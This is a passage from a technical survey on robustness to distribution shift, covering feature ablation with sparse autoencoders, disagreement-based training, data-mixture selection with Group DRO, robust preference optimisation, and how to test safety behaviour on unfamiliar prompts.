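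To derive the last two columns, let $a$ be the average accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $b$ the average accuracy on male nurses and female professors. In the first two groups, a correct guess at profession is also a correct guess at gender. In the other two, exactly one of the guesses is correct. Profession accuracy is therefore $p=(a+b)/2$ and gender accuracy is $g=(a+1-b)/2$, which gives

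$$a=p+g-\tfrac12,\qquad b=p-g+\tfrac12.$$

SHIFT raises accuracy on the unseen groups from 24.5% to 84.5%, and retraining brings it close to the 93.6% of a classifier trained on balanced data. The person's choices seem to work at least as well as choices made with balanced labels, since both give 88.5% profession accuracy. The gap in worst-group accuracy, 76.0% against 62.9%, is less trustworthy. If one unseen group had 62.9% accuracy, the other would need 105.5% to give the average of 84.2%, so at least one of the published figures for the choices made with balanced labels is wrong or comes from a set that is not exactly balanced.

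### Whether removal damages the intended feature

On the groups seen in training, SHIFT lowers accuracy from 99.3% to 92.5%. Most of this drop probably comes from losing gender as a second clue, rather than from losing information about profession that the rejected features also carried, because the classifier trained on balanced data scores 92.4% on the same groups. Biographies are noisy, and a classifier that uses both clues makes fewer mistakes when they agree.

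Ordinary validation would have rejected SHIFT. A held-out sample of male professors and female nurses would have shown the 6.8-point loss but none of the 60-point gain on the unseen groups. The original classifier would also have scored higher on this sample than the one trained on balanced data. In theory the two rules tie on such a sample, but with noisy features a mixture of both beats either one alone.

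Retraining requires caution because it uses the same biased labels. If the removal was thorough, retraining can only help the model make better use of the remaining information, and here it added 6.6 points on the unseen groups. But if some information about gender remains, training on these labels encourages the model to use it. The autoencoders leave between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and SHIFT does not change that part.

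### What the judge has to recognise

SHIFT makes up for the missing data by having a person identify the spurious feature, so it works only if the network represents that feature in a form the person can recognise. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. The features that mattered most for the biographies averaged 81.5, while the corresponding neurons averaged 36.0. Marks and colleagues had also planned to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

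Gender is probably an easy case. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed gender features at different places in the same language model. Profession accuracy was 59% without removal and 88% when they used autoencoders throughout the network, as Marks and colleagues had. Removing features only at the embedding, where each word is represented without its context, gave 86%. Nearly all of the gain came from individual words such as pronouns and first names, so deleting those words from the biographies might have worked about as well. A newer type of autoencoder reached 90% at a single layer.

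A judge would find it harder to classify a word like "compassionate", which may be more common in biographies of both nurses and women. Nobody can tell from the training data which association the classifier relies on, because all the nurses in it are women. In images, a radiologist would recognise a feature that responds to drains, but might not recognise one that responds to the faint noise pattern of a particular scanner.

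Karvonen and colleagues also replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared its ratings with their own on 60 examples and revised the instructions where the two differed. Agreement was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model tended to miss real connections between a feature and a concept. An automated judge reduces the human work SHIFT requires, but agreement was only moderate on concepts that people find easy.

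The judge also needs to know whether the classifier relies on the spurious feature at all. Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on male professors and female nurses using a larger language model, Gemma-2-2B, and the classifier relied mostly on profession. The table gives the accuracies of this classifier and the one based on Pythia-70M, both on balanced data.

| Language model | Profession, before removal | Gender, before removal | Feature removed | Profession, after | Gender, after |
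|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 77% | Gender | 91% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86% | 64% | Profession | 65% | 83% |

For Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues reversed the test and removed profession, because the classifier relied little on gender. With large training batches, its gender accuracy was below 55%, so they used smaller batches to make it rely on both features. The same kind of biased data therefore produced different rules depending on the language model and the batch size. The "after" figures are somewhat optimistic, because they are the best that any autoencoder achieved, and finding the best one required balanced data.

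### When the autoencoder lacks the feature

A person cannot reject a feature that the autoencoder has not found. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, simulated missing features by keeping only one-eighth of each autoencoder's dictionary. They then used five biographies as examples to retrieve similar text from a general collection, and trained specialised versions of the autoencoders on that text.

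| Autoencoders | Worst group after removal | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| General, full size | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, full size | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, one-eighth size | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, one-eighth size | 78.8% | 88.5% |

With the small general dictionaries, gender accuracy was still 68.2% after removal and 68.8% after retraining, so the classifier continued to use gender. Specialised training recovered most of the lost performance. SHIFT can therefore fail because of a poor dictionary even when a person can easily recognise the spurious feature.

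The 12.5-point advantage of the full-size specialised autoencoders is weaker evidence. Muhamed and colleagues used labels from the balanced set to choose which features to remove, and profession accuracy on a development set to choose how many. Their figures for the general autoencoders are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement, so the comparison seems to change both the autoencoder and the selection method. The worst-group accuracy of 88.5% is also too high to fit the other results, because profession and gender accuracies of 90.2% and 53.4% imply an average of 86.8% on the two unseen groups, and the worst group cannot exceed that average. After retraining, the advantage is only half a point.

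### Removing directions during fine-tuning

SHIFT removes features after the classifier has learned to use them. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions during fine-tuning instead. If $v$ is a direction of length one that represents the unwanted concept, removing it changes a layer's activations $h$ to

$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v.$$

Since $v\cdot h'=0$, later layers receive no information along $v$, so training cannot lower the loss by using it. The network must fit the labels with the remaining information. The optional last step of SHIFT is similar, but it trains only a linear classifier instead of the whole network.

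Allowing earlier layers to change also creates a new risk, because training could in principle move information about gender into a direction that nobody has removed. Marks and colleagues did not face this risk because they kept the language model fixed, so the information stayed where the autoencoders had found it. As with SHIFT, someone must first recognise which directions are unwanted.

*FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses written instructions such as "ignore the background" to strengthen or weaken groups of added parameters. Its training uses extra labels built from an already known shortcut, so it does not address the case where nobody can separate the two rules.

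### Training rules to disagree

Another approach trains several rules that all fit the labelled data but give different answers on unlabelled inputs from deployment, then uses a few labels to choose between them. It does not require anyone to name the spurious feature.

Lee and colleagues do this with DivDis, named after its two stages, diversify and disambiguate. Their example has cows on grass and camels on sand in training, and some cows on sand in deployment. DivDis trains one network with several output layers, or heads, $f_1,\dots,f_N$, usually two, and minimises

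$$\sum_i L_{\text{train}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D(f_i).$$

The first term makes every head fit the training labels. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled inputs, which is zero if knowing one prediction does not help guess the other. The third keeps each head's mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix, so that no head can differ from the others by predicting "camel" for every new animal.

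Rewarding disagreement directly would favor a head that always reverses the background rule's answer, even though that head uses the same feature. Penalizing mutual information rules this out. If the four pairings of animal and background are equally common in deployment, the mutual information between the animal rule and the background rule is zero. Between the background rule and its reverse, it is $\log 2\approx0.69$, the same as for two identical heads.

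This depends on the unlabelled inputs. If only 5% of them show an animal on the "wrong" background, the animal and background rules have mutual information of 0.49. The heads can then lower the second term by disagreeing on ordinary images where both rules are right, and only the training loss discourages this. If none of the unlabelled images show a mismatch, they don't favour the animal rule over any other way the heads could differ.

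D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) propose in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate networks one after the other. The first trains normally. The second also fits the training labels, but for each unlabelled input it pays a penalty for agreeing with the first. With two classes, if the networks give class 1 probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the penalty is

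$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big).$$

If the first network gives "cow" a probability of 90%, the penalty is 1.71 when the second network also gives it 90% and 0.20 when the second gives it 10%. Pagliardini and colleagues first tried to train both networks at once, but found this unstable.

The method relies on the assumption that at least one rule is optimal on both the training data and the deployment data. The true deployment rule is then one of the rules that fit the training data, though nobody knows which. The first network's error in deployment therefore cannot exceed its largest disagreement with any of these rules. The second network is an attempt to find the rule that disagrees most, so its disagreement with the first network is a rough indication of how wrong the first might be.

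Taken literally, this bound is not very informative. A flexible enough network can fit all the training labels and give any answers on inputs unlike them, so the largest possible disagreement may be close to 100%. The method relies on networks tending to learn rules based on real features of the images. Even then, the second network could use the colour of the sky instead of the shape of the animal. Adding more heads or networks makes it more likely that one uses the intended feature, but does not guarantee it.

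### How many labels the choice takes

One correctly labelled cow on sand is enough to choose between a perfect animal rule and a perfect background rule. Trained heads also make other mistakes, so one label may favour the worse head. DivDis uses labels for the inputs where the heads disagree most, 16 by default, and keeps the head that gets the most right. If the better of two heads is right on 80% of the disputed images, labelling four of these images at random gives a 3% chance of choosing the wrong head and a 15% chance of a tie. Labelling sixteen reduces these chances to about 0.1% and 0.6%.

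Lee and colleagues report that when the spurious feature predicted every training label, DivDis did better with four deployment labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. This is plausible, because DivDis uses the labels only to choose between two finished rules, while fine-tuning must use them to learn a new one. They also report an improvement of over 15% in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when tuning without background labels, but the Waterbirds training set contains some images in which the bird and background don't match.

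These methods need deployment inputs on which the rules differ, a head that has learned the intended rule, and some way to identify that head. Lee and colleagues suggest that a person could also choose by looking at heatmaps of the image regions that each head uses. This requires no deployment labels, but someone must again recognise the right feature. Someone must also set the strength of the penalty for agreement. They can use accuracy on training-source data to detect when the penalty is so strong that the heads no longer fit the labels, but not to check whether the heads have separated along a useful feature.

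### Checking the result without a balanced test set

The published results for SHIFT all rely on a balanced test set, which someone whose data contains only male professors and female nurses would not have. A few new examples can replace it if the effect is large. Suppose a practitioner finds ten biographies of male nurses and female professors. At the average accuracies in the first table, the original classifier would get two or three right and the SHIFT classifier eight or nine. A rule that accepts any classifier with at least six right would wrongly accept the original about 2% of the time and wrongly reject the SHIFT version about 1% of the time. Ten examples are too few to tell whether retraining helps further, because the improvement from 84.5% to 91.1% amounts to less than one more correct biography in ten.

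If no male nurses or female professors can be found, biographies from other professions can still show whether a classifier relies on gender. A classifier that labels most female architects as nurses and most male architects as professors is probably using gender or something closely tied to it. This check requires gender labels, and it is imperfect because male and female architects may also differ in the work they do.

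A third check is to swap "he" and "she" and change the first names in the held-out biographies, then count how many predictions change. The correct profession stays the same, so every change is evidence that the model relies on gender. Someone who can make these edits reliably could also add the edited biographies to the training set, which would break the correlation between gender and profession. The edits test only the words the editor thought to change, and the architect comparison tests only for gender. Labels on randomly chosen deployment examples could also expose a second spurious feature that nobody suspected.

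## Language-model data mixtures and preference training

The biographies in the last section covered two professions and two genders, so a few new examples could expose a bad rule. Users can send a general-purpose language model any prompt, so its developers have no such short list of cases to check and cannot predict which prompts will arrive or in what proportions. They still have to decide how much of each kind of text to train on and whose judgements of the model's answers to follow. Researchers have applied Group DRO and related methods to both decisions.

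### Choosing a mixture with a small model

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text from many sources. The Pile, a public collection, has 22 sources, including web pages, patents and medical papers, and its default proportions are rules of thumb. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, set the proportions with Group DRO, treating each source as a group. Large models cost too much to train repeatedly, so small ones do the search:

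1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture, such as the default one.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy model, with Group DRO. At each step, measure how far its loss exceeds the reference model's on each source, and raise the weights of the sources with the largest excess.
3. Average the weights over all the steps and discard the proxy model.
4. Sample training text in these proportions and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

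With $L_i$ for the average loss per token on source $i$, the second step aims for

$$\min_\theta\max_q\sum_i q_i\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i(\text{ref})\big].$$

The uncertainty set contains every mixture of the sources. As with the noisy groups discussed earlier, weighting by raw loss would favour text that no model can predict well, such as lists of serial numbers, over text where the model can still improve. Xie and colleagues got lower accuracy using only the proxy model's loss, or only the reference model's, than using the difference between them.

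The excess is a form of regret that takes less compute because it uses a single reference model instead of the best available one for each group. If the reference mixture contains little code, the reference model will be poor at code, and the proxy model will soon match it. The excess then falls to zero even though both models could improve a lot at code.

In the 2023 experiments, the search used models with 280 million parameters and took 8% of the computation needed to train the final 8-billion-parameter model. On five question-answering and word-prediction tasks, the final model was 6.5 points more accurate on average than one trained on the default mixture, and matched that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. The share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, and the share of arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Loss nevertheless fell on all 22 sources. Xie and colleagues suggest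 that a model needs little data from very easy and very hard sources, and that training on the others lowers loss on all sources.

| Size of the proxy model | Average loss of the 8-billion model | Loss on its worst source |
|---|---|---|
| None (default mixture) | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| 70 million | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| 150 million | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| 280 million | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| 1 billion | 1.54 | 1.58 |

All four proxy-model sizes produced mixtures that helped, but the headline result comes from the best of the four, and comparing them required training a large model for each. The 1-billion-parameter proxy was also worse than an ordinary model of its size on all 22 sources. Its loss on its worst source was 2.11, compared with 1.94 for the ordinary model. The mixture it produced still helped, so worst-case training seems to have found a good mixture here without producing a robust model.

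### Replications and rival methods

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared DoReMi and other mixture methods with equal shares for every source, using models with 160 million parameters trained on six combinations of sources. No existing method consistently beat equal shares on average perplexity, and the methods did up to 6.9 points worse. This conflicts with the original DoReMi result less than it seems to, because the large gain on the Pile was over the Pile's default proportions, not equal shares. Xie and colleagues did use equal shares as the baseline on a second collection, GLaM, where a first round of DoReMi did no better. A second round, with a reference model trained on the first round's mixture, performed as well as proportions that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

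Chen, Hu and colleagues attribute the uneven results to each method's assumptions about how proportions affect losses. DoReMi's update implicitly assumes that training on a source helps only that source. The Pile results contradict this, since loss on arXiv papers fell even though their share shrank by 97%. However, the comparison judges DoReMi by average performance, which is not its objective, and uses much smaller models.

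Most of the recent competing methods optimize for a chosen target instead of guarding against every mixture. RegMix, for example, trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts performance from the proportions, and picks the mixture with the best predicted performance. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) developed a similar method for Olmo 3, a family of open language models, targeting average performance on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and commonsense questions. With 1-billion-parameter models, the chosen mixture performed 11.6% better than sampling each source in proportion to its size.

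Those 52 tasks are a proxy validation set, and they were also used to measure the gain. The result is good evidence about deployments that resemble those tasks, but little evidence about medical advice or conversation in Swahili. A developer who uses this method replaces DoReMi's worst-case objective with a guess about what users will want, which may be the better choice if the guess is reasonable.

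*RegMix-D* (2026) lets the mixture change during training. It outperformed RegMix on a 1-billion-parameter model while using a quarter as many small models. *TANDEM* (2026) performed about as well as earlier methods when data were plentiful and clearly better when data were scarce.

All these methods rely on small models to rank mixtures in the same order as large ones would. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) finds that data choice usually affects small and large models similarly, even across a 175-fold difference in computation, but that much smaller models can fail to predict the effect. RegMix's 1-million-parameter models are probably too small. In tests by Chen, Murray and colleagues, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with those of 1-billion-parameter models, compared with more than 0.89 for models of 15 million parameters or more.

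How well a small model ranks data mixtures also depends on the evaluation target. In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025), models of every size ranked 55 mixtures well by loss on one web source. When the ranking had to be right for three broader averages at once, 70-million-parameter models were much less accurate than 280-million-parameter ones. So a small model that ranks mixtures well for one kind of text may still rank them poorly for a developer who cares about many kinds.

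Training settings can also keep small-run results from transferring to large models. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 training runs, reports that picking a few top recipes from small runs at standard learning rates can raise the large model's validation loss by more than 0.25, about the size of DoReMi's improvement on the Pile. With learning rates below 0.0001, the rank correlation between small and large models rose above 0.92.

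### Groups of raters

After pretraining, developers adjust a model to human comparisons of answers. In each comparison, a rater sees a prompt $x$ and prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big]\Big),$$

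which is small when training has raised the probability of the preferred answer, relative to a fixed starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, by more than that of the rejected one. (Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant, not a list of group shares.)

If most raters come from one country, the average preference-training loss mostly reflects their views. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies Group DRO to this loss. The method adds the rater's group to the prompt and raises the weights of groups with high accumulated loss. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups in the data.

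They tested a version with a squared loss on Gemma-2B, a small open model, using survey answers from five countries.

| Country | Survey questions |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | 572 |
| Egypt | 570 |
| India | 376 |
| China | 309 |
| Japan | 712 |

The preferred answer was the most popular option in a country, and the rejected answer was a random other option. Ramesh and colleagues' plots of five runs show that the robust version had a lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training. Most of the extra weight went to the second and fifth groups. If the numbering follows their list of countries, these are Egypt and Japan, two of the larger groups. In that case, weighting by group size would have missed the problem, which they attribute to the original model being worse at these groups' answers. They expect the robust version to have no significant advantage when groups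 are balanced and equally difficult.

The test also avoids the problem that led Xie and colleagues to use excess loss. Raters within a group often disagree. If they split 60 to 40 on every comparison, the lowest possible DPO loss is 0.67, compared with 0.20 for a 95 to 5 split, so reweighting would keep giving the more divided group extra weight. The experiment had no such disagreement because each country had a single winning option per question.

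### Nearby preference distributions

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for group labels. Its method guards against every distribution of prompts, answers and preferences within a given distance of the training distribution, using either of two distance measures.

The Kullback-Leibler version allows only reweighting of the comparisons in the training set. In practice, it gives comparison $i$, with loss $\ell_i$, a weight proportional to $e^{(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/\tau}$, where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss. A smaller $\tau$ means more emphasis on high losses. The Wasserstein version also allows the comparisons themselves to move a little. It approximates the worst such movement by adding a penalty to the DPO loss,

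$$\rho\,\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i\|\nabla_{z}\ell(z_i)\|^2},$$

which is large when small changes to a comparison $z_i$ would change its loss a lot.

At least in theory, robust DPO needs more data than ordinary DPO. For a simplified class of models, the bound on the parameter error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ comparisons, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would close the gap.

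In their first test, they trained GPT-2, a small, older language model, on artificial preferences that gave a weight of 0.1 to expressions of anger and 0.9 to fear, then raised the weight on anger in evaluation. DPO performed best when the evaluation weights were close to the training weights but got much worse as they moved away, while both robust versions stayed steady. In the second test, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences based on the ArmoRM reward model's scores for pairs of objectives, such as correctness and helpfulness. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five objectives used for evaluation, including some not used in training.

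The third test used six public benchmarks to evaluate models trained on ArmoRM's overall preferences. The table shows the results for three of the benchmarks and the average across all six.

| Model | Method | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | DPO, stopped early | 48% | 8% | 35% | 28.3% |
| Llama 1B | Kullback-Leibler, $\tau=0.05$ | 56% | 8% | 32% | 29.3% |
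| Llama 1B | Wasserstein, $\rho=0.01$ | 52% | 9% | 34% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3B | DPO | 55% | 8% | 36% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3B | Kullback-Leibler, $\tau=0.005$ | 74% | 19% | 35% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3B | Wasserstein, $\rho=0.005$ | 62% | 6% | 36% | 34.0% |
| Llama 8B | DPO | 62% | 3% | 44% | 36.8% |
| Llama 8B | Kullback-Leibler, $\tau=0.01$ | 75% | 22% | 36% | 42.0% |

The gains in instruction following are large, but the multistep reasoning score fell by 8 points on the largest model. The DPO baseline also looks weak. It scored 3% in mathematics with the 8-billion-parameter model and 8% with the two smaller ones, which suggests that the DPO run damaged the largest model's ability or the format of its answers. Some of the robust version's advantage may come from avoiding that damage. Scores for the models before preference training would help settle this, but the published comparison does not include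 them.

The small values of $\tau$ also allow "nearby" distributions to be far from the training distribution. If two losses differ by 0.1, the larger one gets 2.7 times the weight at $\tau=0.1$ and about 22,000 times the weight at $\tau=0.01$. If applied as written, the formula at $\tau=0.01$ trains on little more than the comparison with the highest loss in each batch, so a single wrong preference could dominate a step. The uncertainty set is then close to the largest that the training comparisons allow.

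### Weighting answers by closeness to a target

Many preference datasets mix answers that people chose with answers written by language models. Distribution-aware optimisation for robust alignment (DoRA), from Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, gives more weight to examples whose answers resemble a target distribution, in practice the answers that raters preferred. A small classifier learns to recognise these answers, and its probabilities become a bounded weight $h_i$, much as in the density-ratio method for unlabelled inputs. Training then minimises

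$$\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{h_i\ell_i/\lambda}\Big).$$

This weighting emphasises an example only if it has both a high loss and a high $h_i$. Suppose a mislabelled example has a loss of 2 and a good one has a loss of 0.7. With $\lambda=1$ and no classifier, the mislabelled example gets 3.7 times the weight of the good one. If the classifier gives the mislabelled example an $h_i$ of 0.2 and the good one an $h_i$ of 1.5, the good example gets 14 times the weight of the mislabelled one.

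The assumed uncertainty set contains target distributions that each make up a share $\alpha$ of the training answers, so an answer can be at most $1/\alpha$ times as common in the target as in training. CVaR uses the same cap. The target must therefore already be present in the training data.

Zhu and colleagues added DoRA to three training methods and tested each on two models and two datasets. One dataset, HH-RLHF, contains conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other contains summaries. Each prompt had four answers, two of them from another language model. GPT-4o judged each trained model's answers against the ones raters had preferred. DoRA raised the win rate in 11 of 12 comparisons, typically by 2 or 3 percentage points. The largest gain, from 72.8% to 84.0%, was for the LIRE method with Mistral on HH-RLHF.

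In that case, the classifier's weights alone gave a win rate of 80.8%, while the worst-case objective alone lowered it to 65.0%. On summaries, the worst-case objective alone lowered LIRE's win rate from 82.5% to 70.0%, and the full method lowered it to 81.0%. Most of DoRA's benefit for LIRE seems to come from information about the target. On UltraFeedback, where the preferred answers come from several sources, DoRA slightly lowered the score of one of the three methods, from 18.8% to 18.3%. Zhu and colleagues think the classifier may have been less useful there.

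### How researchers chose the robustness settings

All of these methods still need validation to set the size of the uncertainty set or the parameter that controls it.

Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda=1$ throughout. They support this choice with win rates for values from 0.5 to 4 using Mistral on HH-RLHF, a setting that also appears in their main results. Any bias in the judge, such as one towards confident answers, would therefore affect both the choice of $\lambda$ and the reported gain. Xu and colleagues trained the robust versions for two epochs because that was the best stopping point for DPO. Their values of $\tau$ range from 0.1 for the smallest model to 0.005 for the larger ones, and their main results include no rule for choosing a value for a new model. Ramesh and colleagues leave the right balance between average and worst-group performance to future work.

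The tests also differ in whether the shift they measure is one that the method claims to cover.

| Method | Shift in the test | Is it inside the uncertainty set? |
|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | Any one source of the Pile alone | Yes |
| DoReMi | Question-answering tasks | Not in general, since they are not mixtures of the sources |
| Group-robust preferences | Any one of the five countries alone | Yes |
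| Kullback-Leibler and Wasserstein DPO | More weight on anger | Only if the radius is large enough |
| Kullback-Leibler and Wasserstein DPO | Public benchmarks | No, since they contain no preference comparisons |
| DoRA | Comparison with preferred answers from the same dataset | Yes, if the classifier's target is right, but the kind of prompt stays the same |

The anger test shows how large the radius may need to be. If one answer expresses only anger and another only fear, each scoring 1 on its own emotion and 0 on the other, raters prefer the angry answer 31% of the time under the training weights. They would prefer it 73% of the time if only anger counted. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new preferences from the old ones is 0.37, so a radius of 0.1 would not cover a population of such pairs. A practitioner could make this calculation for a suspected change, but would have to guess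 how preferences will move.

Gains on test distributions outside the uncertainty set can be real, as they probably were for DoReMi. But the theory does not explain them, so there is no guarantee of similar gains on other kinds of prompts.

### Safety behaviour on unfamiliar prompts

A developer concerned with safety wants the model to keep refusing dangerous requests when they arrive in an unfamiliar form, such as another language, a role-play or a long document, and to keep answering harmless ones. None of the results above measures this. HH-RLHF comes closest because some of its comparisons concern harmful requests, but a single win rate averages over all the comparisons. If 2% of the test prompts were harmful and the share of those with a good answer fell from 95% to 50%, the overall win rate would drop by at most 0.9 points. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues report standard deviations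 of about 0.9 to 1.8 points for the win rates of DoRA and ordinary DPO in their pairwise comparison.

Treating harmful requests as a separate group would prevent the average from hiding poor results on them. Ramesh and colleagues suggest such groups but tested only groups based on country. Even with such groups, Group DRO and the Kullback-Leibler version cannot help with requests in a form missing from the data, such as code. The Wasserstein version can cover new inputs, but only those close to the old ones under its distance measure, and a translated request may be far from the original despite having the same meaning. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that "robustness to represented shifts is not universal alignment" and lists this mismatch between distance and meaning among the limits of robust DPO, along with systematically wrong preference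 labels.

As with the biographies, the training comparisons may fit two rules equally well: refusing harmful requests, and refusing requests worded like those in the training set. Concept ablation during fine-tuning could then help if someone recognised the wording as a separate feature.

A more informative test would use a reserved domain, as described earlier. Developers could train on some forms of request, tune $\tau$, $\rho$ or $\lambda$ on a second form, and keep a third for a single final test, with harmful and harmless versions of each. They would report the error rates on harmful and harmless requests separately, because a model that refuses everything unfamiliar would look perfectly safe if tested only on harmful ones. With 300 harmful requests in the final form and a true failure rate of 5%, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, which is small enough to detect a high failure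 rate but too large to confirm a rate of one in a thousand.
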